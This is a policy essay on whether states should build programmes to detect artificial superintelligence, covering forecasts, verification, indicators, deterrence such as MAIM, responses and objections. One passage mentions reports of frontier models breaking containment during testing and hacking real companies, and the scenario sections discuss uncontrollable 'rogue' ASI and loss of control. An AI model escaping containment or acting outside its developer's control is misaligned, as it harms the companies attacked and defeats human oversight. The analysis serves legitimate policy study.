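# Should states build their own means of detecting artificial superintelligence?

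## What it would mean for a state to detect superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many AI companies say they want to build it, and some governments and researchers argue that a state should be able to tell for itself when anyone, at home or abroad, is close to doing so. A national detection programme is a standing effort to make that judgement. No state has publicly shown that it can do this reliably. Most writing on the subject therefore discusses proposals and models, and writers often mean different things by "detecting" and even by "superintelligence".

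### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Researchers usually separate ASI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), which reports on a workshop a Canadian think tank held with the Canadian government, places AGI and ASI on a single scale of capability. How capable a system must be to count as ASI is less settled. The report at one point describes ASI as AI more capable than all of humanity combined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want to halt ASI development, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could outperform every individual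 person and still be less capable than humanity combined, so it might meet the second definition but not the first.

On most accounts, AGI would lead to ASI through the automation of AI research. If AI systems came to do most of that work, they could build better AI systems, which would do the research faster still. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that might follow. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat an intelligence explosion as one of five paths AI progress could take up to 2030. On the other four, progress stalls, levels off, stays fast, or accelerates as far as AGI. They call the stall unlikely and leave the rest open.

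In US government documents, "Super Intelligence" now means AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text of the order, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), gives the new term exactly the scope of the old one in US law. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026), the statutory definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which would seem to include a film-recommendation engine. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the order changes no statute. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new definition, which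 only Congress could enact. Eastern Eye reports that the Director of National Intelligence will lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but that name also refers to AI in general and is not evidence of a US programme to detect ASI.

### Forecasting, detecting, verifying, responding

A state that wants to detect artificial superintelligence (ASI) might be trying to forecast when it will arrive, tell whether a particular project is close to building it, verify what a known project is doing, or respond. Being good at one of these tasks helps little with the others.

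Forecasting needs no access to any project, but forecasters disagree about the date and often mean different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to ASI, arrives before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of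 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited later dates from independent experts, whose medians for the automation of AI research ran from 2028 to 2033. Cass-Beggs and da Mota name no date, because they think progress might slow in some key areas before 2030. Forecasts can also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed. In November, after an outside assessment of a single company, Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

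To detect ASI, someone in government has to judge that a particular laboratory or ministry is close to it at a particular time. Even a state that fully believed the 2027 forecasts would not know which project to worry about. Public statements by a frontier developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models) do not settle the question either. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". He may well know things that governments do not, but his post gave them no evidence they could check.

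Verification starts from a project that a state already knows about or suspects, and establishes to an agreed level of confidence what that project is doing. States can do some of this without the other side's help, using their own satellites, sensors and signals collection, known as national technical means. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also use inspections and monitoring of chips. It would limit compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, counted in chips or in total operations (FLOP). Parties would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An inspector could check compliance with these limits without deciding whether a model was superintelligent. But the limits are only a proxy for dangerous capabilities, and Scher and colleagues say that "nobody knows" what scale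 of training would produce particularly dangerous ones. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same compute each year, so a limit that looks cautious now may not stay cautious.

Response is whatever a state does with the answer. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang put forward in 2025. Under MAIM, states would deter one another from seeking sole control of ASI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes the sequence, in which a state detects that a rival is making significant progress and then acts to disable the project. The threat won't deter anyone if detection is unreliable. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, links detection and response even more closely. It calls for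 US officials and laboratory leaders to meet every week, piece together weak signals and reach decisions before they have complete information. There is a good argument for acting quickly, but how much information is enough depends on the decision. Officials should want much more evidence before sabotaging a foreign data centre than before telephoning a company.

### What there is to find

The most familiar intelligence problem here is a rival state's secret ASI project. The people running it know what they have and work to hide it. Scher and colleagues expect every party to an ASI agreement to want assurance that the others have no such project. The number of projects also matters. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios, a single controllable ASI brings a risk of global tyranny, while two or more bring a risk of extremely fast AI-driven war. A detection programme that found one project but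 missed another would mislead its government about which danger it faced.

Commercial confidentiality, a more ordinary barrier, hides a company's unreleased systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that the acceleration came from internal models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that an observer who saw only the released models could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic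 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), similarly says that outsiders and policymakers find it hard to judge the rate because most research happens within the laboratories.

A state has one advantage over a company on its own soil, the power to legislate. The United States has so far preferred a voluntary approach. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. If a company kept a system for its own research, that check would come late or never.

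A system acting outside its developer's control is a different case, because the developer may know no more than anyone else. TVW mentions reports of frontier models that broke containment during testing and hacked into real companies. To find a much more capable system doing the same, a state would presumably look for intrusions and unexplained computer use, and its satellites would be of little help. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, draws a related distinction between the competition with China and a race towards superintelligence itself, which the speaker does not see as a contest between nations. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger threat.

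One of these cases can also lead to another. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A government that had correctly judged the company's system would then also have to find a rival's secret project.

The most important of these targets differs by state. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. The system closest to ASI is probably in a private company under US jurisdiction, so much of the US government's task is to get legal access, though it also needs to monitor Chinese projects. China has more to look for abroad. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the US frontier. According to AI Frontiers, it is safe to assume that China already monitors both US companies and US government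 research facilities.

A middle power is a state with real resources and influence but no leading frontier developer of its own. Almost all its targets are abroad, and it cannot order any of them to give it access. Canada is one such state. Its Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in March 2025 that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe. The roughly 30 participants included intelligence officials and people from AI companies. The main finding was that governments must prepare for a range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. If the leading AI powers will not cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later. For a country in Canada's position, a warning would probably be most useful as a reason to start negotiating.

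### Signs and mistakes

An indicator is an observable sign that should appear, or grow stronger, if a project nears ASI. It is more useful the less often it appears for other reasons. A large new data centre is as consistent with a company expecting to sell more subscriptions as it is with a superintelligence project. A startling scientific result seems like stronger evidence, but it can also be hard to interpret. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Common Dreams reported the claim as unverified. Even if the proof holds, it would show great ability in one field, with an expert working alongside the model, whereas ASI requires superiority in nearly all fields.

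A false alarm is a warning that ASI is near when it is not. A miss is a failure to warn when ASI is near, or a warning that comes too late to act on. With a given set of indicators, officials who warn on weaker evidence will miss less often but raise more false alarms, and waiting for stronger evidence has the opposite effect. Only better indicators can reduce both kinds of error. The right balance depends on what the government intends to do after a warning, since a false alarm does little harm if it leads to an awkward meeting but could start a conflict if it leads to sabotage.

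### No test and no single event

A nuclear explosion is a distinct event that distant instruments can record, but the arrival of ASI probably would not be. A training run produces a model's weights, which are a very large set of numbers. Scher and colleagues stress that the inner workings of these systems remain effectively opaque, so no one can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. Evaluators can set a model tasks and compare its performance with people's, but there is no agreement on which tasks would count, which people to compare it with, or by how much it would have to outperform them.

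The beginning of an intelligence explosion would be just as unclear. Mowshowitz grants that AI does not start to improve itself at a fixed minute, although he finds it useful to speak of a point where the process has clearly begun. The Anthropic assessment's central estimate was that progress had sped up 1.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Human researchers were still directing the work. Lifland and colleagues take these findings as a sign that an intelligence explosion is probably coming in 2027, but a more sceptical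 reader could take the low end of the range and see little change. METR had internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees, which is more than a foreign intelligence service would usually have.

A detection programme therefore needs milestones to track a gradual approach to superintelligence. Forecasters have supplied some. The AI Futures Project places an "automated coder" before the superhuman AI researcher, and considers this milestone reached when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such definitions are more useful to forecasters than to intelligence agencies because they depend on what a company would choose if forced, and a company may pass the milestone while keeping all its engineers. A state would have to measure something else, such as how much research AI systems carry out or how quickly successive internal models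 improve, and then argue about what the measurements imply.

A detection programme would also have to decide how early to warn. If only months might separate the automation of AI research from ASI, a warning issued only once ASI exists would come too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. By the same reasoning, a useful alarm would come at about that stage, when AI systems are still well short of ASI. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether the greatest risks lie in this "ambiguous pre-AGI period". Whether or not they do, the programme would have to persuade its own government during that period, with evidence that a reasonable official could dispute.

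## The case for a national detection programme

Supporters of a national detection programme rely on five claims: ASI could shift power decisively towards whoever controls it, or endanger everyone if nobody does; a developer could build it before outsiders knew; a government with early warning could do something useful; that government could not fully trust what developers and other states told it; and a programme would cost little compared with what is at stake. The argument needs all five, but some are more contested than others. Few people would object to a government checking what a company tells it about unreleased models. People disagree much more about whether ASI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and whether a warning would be good enough to act on.

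Parts of the argument appear in several documents, most of them American. These often discuss AGI, and call for "visibility" or "situational awareness" rather than a detection programme. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, interviewed in its *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), says that leaders must at a minimum "take steps to avoid technological surprise". He thinks it is prudent to prepare because AGI is plausible and would matter so much, though he does not claim to know how AI will develop.

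### Power and danger

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, warn that destabilising advances in AI could "rupture the balance of power" and make conflict between great powers more likely. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) raises the possibility of "wonder weapons" that could overwhelm cyber defences and intelligence systems. Those systems would presumably include the ones a rival used to detect ASI, so a state has reason to want warning before such weapons exist.

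The Canadian workshop of March 2025 considered loss of control as well as shifts in power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built its scenarios from three unknowns: how capable AI becomes by 2030, whether people can reliably control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Five levels of capability, two of control and three of competition give 30 combinations, and the workshop took up five scenarios:

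- In "AI Stall", capabilities stay roughly where they are and the main danger is misuse.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI is more advanced but short of AGI, and people gradually lose influence as they hand decisions over to it.
- In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors have ASI that they can control.
- In "Hyperpower", only one does.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, so a scenario's inclusion does not mean it is likely. They think humans are highly unlikely to control ASI if it arrives soon, but they included the two controllable versions because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them.

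Under the recommendations, governments should limit AI systems that could help attackers cause catastrophic harm, promote reliable ones, and decide where not to automate. They should also negotiate arms-control agreements and build checks that stop any one person or faction from taking control of powerful AI. The recommendations include a worldwide ban on developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The executive summary does not recommend a detection programme, but a ban on unauthorised ASI would be hard to enforce unless somebody could tell when a project was approaching it.

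The "Rogue ASI" scenario also strengthens the case for detection by making it independent of whether anyone wins a race, since many researchers doubt that the race has a winner. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that expecting an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives states into an all-out race. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Frelinger speaks of "self-induced fears" about what AGI would do. Others question whether ASI is coming at all. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that superintelligence is "not a given".

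A government that worries mainly about power will want to watch its rivals, but if it worries mainly about loss of control, watching its own companies is at least as important.

### Building it before others know

In early 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek became the first laboratory outside the United States to replicate OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning. Mike Kuiken sits on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors China for Congress. When Axios (2025) asked him about DeepSeek, he said Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China is.

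Kuiken also said, when explaining his support for a government programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, that the United States should not rely on its intelligence agencies to announce one day what China had achieved. The risk of surprise does not by itself favour detection, because someone who expects to be surprised can race to build AGI instead of watching for others to build it.

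An intelligence explosion could be much faster than anything DeepSeek did. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that the leading project might make decades of progress in a few months. They expect AGI to be a brief stage, because a developer with one such system could immediately run many copies in parallel. They treat a plateau as nearly equivalent to continued fast progress, because people living through a plateau could not rule out a breakthrough that would end it.

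The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a more gradual process. It reports on a roundtable that the Federation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, held in the US Capitol in September 2025 with about 80 participants from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. Speakers expected the most important capabilities to emerge piecemeal. They also described AI research as largely open, global and led by private companies, unlike the secret and centralised Manhattan Project. If they are right, outsiders should have several chances to notice that something is happening, though each sign would be less dramatic.

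Participants thought existing benchmarks were poor guides to strategic risk. The Federation's policy options therefore include "signposts" to indicate when AI can automate large parts of research and development, work autonomously over long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Automated research is the most useful signpost for detecting ASI, because it is the usual route to an intelligence explosion. The other two would matter even without one. Participants also suggested watching for more bioweapons activity as AI improves. An increase could warn that people were misusing fairly ordinary AI systems, but it would reveal little about how close anyone was to ASI.

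### Whose word to take

AI companies may exaggerate their progress to attract investment and staff. For this kind of reason, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise caution about company claims that AGI could arrive as early as 2027, although they note that whistleblowers, independent experts and participants in prediction markets have found similar dates plausible. A company might also understate its capabilities, for instance to avoid regulation or keep a lead secret.

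Governments still need the companies, which, as Segal points out, know most about what their models can and cannot do. The Federation of American Scientists' options would address this with a secure channel through which developers could report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of punishment, and with enough technical expertise inside government to test models independently. The two work best together, because officials without that expertise would have to rely on the companies' interpretation of what they report, while government experts could test only released models unless they had access to others.

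The options also include a central hub for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together terrorism intelligence from across the government. The hub would combine threat reports, analyse emerging risks and support joint exercises, but would not direct AI development. Of the roundtable's options, this is the closest to a national detection programme, though the hub would do more than watch for ASI. The Federation offers the whole list for discussion and does not say that participants endorsed it.

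Foreign governments are harder to rely on for information. A rival has reasons to mislead, and roundtable participants thought that low trust and limited transparency between the United States and China already raised the risk of miscalculation. Allies are more trustworthy but may not share everything. This matters most to middle powers, which depend on others for much of what they know.

### Keeping options open

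Matt Chessen's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (RAND, September 2026) gives the most developed reason for wanting better information. It starts from the view that nobody yet knows which policy towards superintelligence is right. Chessen argues that committing too early or too late would close off options, so the United States should build the capacity to choose later while protecting both its geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival "with agency".

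Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the strategy in more detail. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in how Washington treats AI companies. By his account the strategy has four parts:

- an ecosystem in which people and AI can coexist, with investment in safety and in sharing the benefits
- a security architecture for AI
- national security institutions that have adapted to it
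- citizens, firms and governments that are able to respond, with "break-glass" plans for a crisis

As part of the security architecture, the United States would develop tools to understand frontier AI systems at home and abroad, including the compute behind them, and technology to verify any future agreements. This aim is much broader than detecting ASI, and some of this visibility could come from cooperation with companies.

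The strategy compares seven possible policies, and most would need better information than the United States now has:

| Policy | What the United States would do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others | How far rivals have got |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China | Whether partners are keeping to shared rules |
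| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased deployment and independent evaluation | What new models can do, and what has gone wrong with them |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | Whether anyone has crossed a threshold |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop foreign programmes, by destroying them if necessary | Which programmes exist, where they are and how advanced |
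| Continuity of society | Create hardened, self-sustaining settlements after other strategies fail | That danger is near, early enough to build them |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid iteration to produce safety | Comparatively little about rivals |

The middle column follows Clark's summary, and the last column is an inference from it. Better visibility would be useful under many policies, so it looks like a good investment, but one programme could not easily serve them all. Under a moratorium, inspectors might have permission to enter a data centre, whereas deterrence would require intelligence about a government trying to hide its data centre.

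RAND also names five uncertainties that should guide the choice: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether people and AI can coexist, whether states can restrain themselves, whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, and whether states can suppress rival programmes. Monitoring would help most with the first, by showing how fast systems were improving. It might also provide some evidence about restraint if states had made promises that others could check. It would reveal much less about whether humans could live safely alongside ASI, and a government with excellent intelligence could still choose the wrong policy. Clark thinks the United States is now mostly following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its headlights or brakes.

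### What a government could do with a warning

How sure a government should be before it responds depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and whether the government could undo its response.

| Response | Certainty needed | Likely cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harden networks and critical infrastructure | Low | Money and staff time, though better security has other uses |
| Open talks with a rival | Low | Some embarrassment, and perhaps a hint of what the state knows |
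| Convene allies | Low to moderate | Allies take the next warning less seriously |
| Prepare the public | Low for general advice, high for announcing that ASI is near | Little for advice, panic and lost trust for an announcement |
| Demand access to a domestic developer's models | Moderate | Delay, legal disputes and a worse relationship |
| Restrict exports of chips or other technology | Moderate to high | Lost trade and possible retaliation |
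| Halt a domestic project | High | A lost lead and delayed benefits |
| Sabotage or attack a foreign project | Near certainty | Possibly war |

Hardening networks is the easiest measure to justify. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend it as a defence against malicious users of AI, and it would also help against human hackers. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) goes further and makes the central goal of AI policy resilience (the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover).

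Talks require little certainty either, because the two sides can disagree about how close ASI is. In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's paper on cooperation between the two countries describes that modest agreement as a possible foundation for later restraint on AGI. Export restrictions carry more risk, and the Federation of American Scientists' options include consulting allies before any major step that affects AI supply chains.

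A government also has to be able to reach a decision in time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games in which players, acting as US policymakers, faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited public anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible and agree on a response in time. RAND recommends playbooks for incidents and more government visibility into frontier AI development. The games did not test a warning of ASI, but officials who received one would probably face similar problems.

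Warning might also help a state benefit from AI-driven discoveries. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by RAND researchers, argues that these discoveries will spread quickly to rivals, and that Washington has a short time to turn them into lasting advantages. To do so, it would need institutions that could anticipate and assess breakthroughs and develop new security capabilities from them. Wrongly assessing a breakthrough would usually waste some money.

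*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contains the most extreme responses. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants the US government to start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures against Chinese AI. He describes missile strikes on data centres as the most dangerous option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Stokes is right that officials should settle the standard of evidence before a crisis, when they have time to think and no particular target in mind.

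The case for detection is weaker at both ends of this range. A government can harden its networks today without a warning, so a programme adds little there. A warning would make the most difference to a decision to attack, but a mistake there would also do the most harm. The case is strongest in between, for measures that a government could reverse but that are too expensive or disruptive to keep up permanently. For example, it might restrict some exports for a few months or put inspectors inside a domestic laboratory.

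### Small costs and large stakes

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a five per cent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to plan. Participants at the Washington roundtable disagreed about dates but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthened the case for early planning. They favoured "no-regrets" steps, which would be worthwhile across many possible futures. Independent model testing is a good example, because governments already use AI and need to know when it fails. A large intelligence effort devoted to foreign ASI projects is a weaker example, because it would lose much of its value if ASI were decades away.

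The five per cent argument supports planning more clearly than it supports detection. A detection programme is worth having if

p × q × L > C + F

where p is the chance that someone comes close to building ASI, q is the chance that the programme then gives a warning that prevents the harm, L is the size of that harm, C is the cost of running the programme, and F is the expected harm from false alarms and from rivals' reactions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's figure concerns only p. Suppose that p is five per cent and q is one per cent. The programme would then have a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the harm, which might still justify a considerable budget if the harm were a global catastrophe. With q at zero, no stakes would be high enough.

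The argument from cost is strong if a warning leads only to talks and better network security, because F should then be small. If a warning could lead to an attack on another nuclear power, the programme would carry a serious risk however small its budget.

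## The case against a national detection programme

Some objections apply to any attempt to detect ASI. If there is no threshold to find, or no useful response to a warning, even an international agency with access to every laboratory would achieve little. Other objections apply mainly to a state acting alone, which has to spy on rivals and whose analysts answer to a single government. Most of the critics were arguing about how governments should treat AI in general, or whether states could deter one another from building ASI, rather than about detection programmes, so applying their arguments to detection requires some inference.

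### No threshold to find

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that enlarging today's language models would not be nearly enough. He may be right, but a government that shared his doubts could still want to know if somebody found a way to build them.

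The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that is harder for supporters of detection to answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, or how much it can change its environment. Because they think power depends on what people allow a system to do, they see no level of capability at which humans must lose control. They also reject the usual picture of superintelligence, arguing that intelligence does not fit on a single scale and that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own.

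On this view, measuring AI progress more carefully would not rescue a detection programme, because no particular moment matters that much. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter, they divide definitions of AGI into three kinds. Each would cause a detection programme a different problem, and definitions of ASI have the same weaknesses:

- Some definitions concern AI's effects, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. These describe the economy as much as the AI system, so an agency could confirm that a system met the definition only after people had put it to work almost everywhere.
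- Others concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect. Researchers have no dependable way to observe this.
- The most common kind relies on test results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which revealed little about whether it could practise law.

Narayanan returned to the subject in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing. He wrote that AI can take over tasks without automating the whole research process, and that even automating the whole process would not necessarily speed up progress or start an intelligence explosion. He pointed to software teams that still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, even though AI now writes nearly all their code. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests that automation may speed up progress more than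 he thought.

The best reply comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who accept that they could be wrong about AI improving itself and want early warning systems for that possibility. Narayanan thinks a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, would be easier to regulate than superintelligence. Toner (2026) similarly advises people who expect a sudden change to drop the term "AGI" and name the milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research. A detection programme could follow this advice by watching for a closed loop.

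There is still disagreement about whether the self-improvement loop will happen and how much it would matter. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts it two to ten years away. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that, if the argument for superintelligence is correct, the first country to cross the self-improvement threshold might gain a lasting advantage. Ordinary benchmarks will not settle the disagreement soon. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) finds that the two camps expect much the same in the near term, including high benchmark scores alongside failures at routine real-world tasks.

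The objection would fail if a developer stopped using human researchers and each new model still arrived faster, or improved more, than the last. It would also be weaker if AI became better at transferring skills. Narayanan expects progress to be slow because AI will need experience inside real organisations, but in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asks him what would happen if AI could learn in fields where data is plentiful and apply those lessons elsewhere. The argument also has a large gap for defence ministries, which would get little reassurance from slow adoption by hospitals and law firms, because both of the 2025 essays exclude military AI.

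### Too unreliable to act on

An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that, even if there is something to find, the United States and China could observe it in each other well enough for MAIM to work.

One objection is that the most obvious signs of AI progress are poor proxies for it. The MAIM proposal concentrates on compute, chips and data centres, but progress can also come from new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. DeepSeek developed R1 for considerably less than US companies were spending on frontier models, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. When R1 appeared in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief's conclusion that US intelligence had not provided a warning.

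The speed of AI progress makes this worse. Progress may come in bursts, so a laboratory could achieve a breakthrough and deploy it, or lose control of it, before anyone outside understands what has happened. A government with one alarming report would then have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking. If it believed that losing the race meant permanent subordination, it might attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to strike first.

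There are also many places to watch. According to AI Frontiers, at least a dozen US laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in allied countries. The publication also argues that detection is easier for China, because security at US laboratories is lax. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, although many release their models openly. Hendrycks et al. suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once development is more dispersed, but those tools do not exist yet.

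The last difficulty is espionage. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to ASI may also learn how to build it, and the target cannot easily tell which of the two the spy was after. Each side therefore has reason to hide more of its work, and perhaps to spread false information that understates its progress.

AI Frontiers gives examples of a false alarm and a missed threat. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and prepare to sabotage it. Or it might miss a powerful new model design. Poor proxies and sudden progress would make detection harder for any outside observer, including an international one, but dispersed development and escalating espionage are worse problems for a state that watches its rivals without their consent.

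Most of this is an argument against attacking on the basis of a warning. AI Frontiers itself proposes repairing MAIM by tracking more metrics and agreeing on clear thresholds for action. More metrics would help detect breakthroughs like DeepSeek's, but each one also adds another way to mistake ordinary activity for something suspicious. R1 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it showed that a follower could catch up cheaply and without much notice, not that a project could pull far ahead of everyone else unnoticed.

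Governments could use past cases to test the objection that detection is hopeless. They could give analysts only the information that was available to outsiders before several known advances, mixed with information about projects that came to nothing. If the analysts picked out R1 without also flagging many ordinary cloud projects, the objection would be much weaker.

### No useful response

A correct warning is worth nothing to a government that would do the same without it. There has to be some measure that the government would take only after a warning, and enough time to carry it out. If T is the time between the warning and the danger, D the time needed to decide and R the time needed to respond, the warning helps only if

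T > D + R

With six months' notice and two months of argument, a government would have four months left. In that time it could convene its allies or disconnect some sensitive systems, but not replace the old software in every hospital.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, doubt that governments can do much to stop powerful AI from spreading. Nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with the advantage that bombs need enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. Other states can match frontier capabilities within months, and openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones. On this view, a government warned about a rival's project could delay it only briefly. Scher and colleagues disagree. Their proposed agreement treats chips as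 a bottleneck that states could control.

The objection is strongest for middle powers such as Canada, which could neither halt an American company's project nor sabotage a Chinese one. If its government could do nothing in response, a warning might only frighten people.

But a state can benefit from knowing about a project even if it does not stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and that governments should build early warning systems. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly for developing the capacity to govern AI while its capabilities and risks remain deeply uncertain. Under that approach, a government would prepare its responses alongside its means of detection, which would shorten both D and R.

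It is unclear whether governments would act on a warning from a detection programme. In the US, the government that would have to act has a poor record on resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame on decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure.

An exercise could show who is right. One group of officials would receive a realistic warning, another would receive none, and the organisers would compare what each finished before the danger arrived. If the warned group completed something valuable that the other did not, the objection would fail for that state. Each country would need to run its own version, because a measure available to the United States may not be available to Canada.

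### Better uses for the money

A detection programme is useful only if someone comes close to building ASI, whereas many other defences are useful either way. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies find weaknesses in their systems. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, which would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

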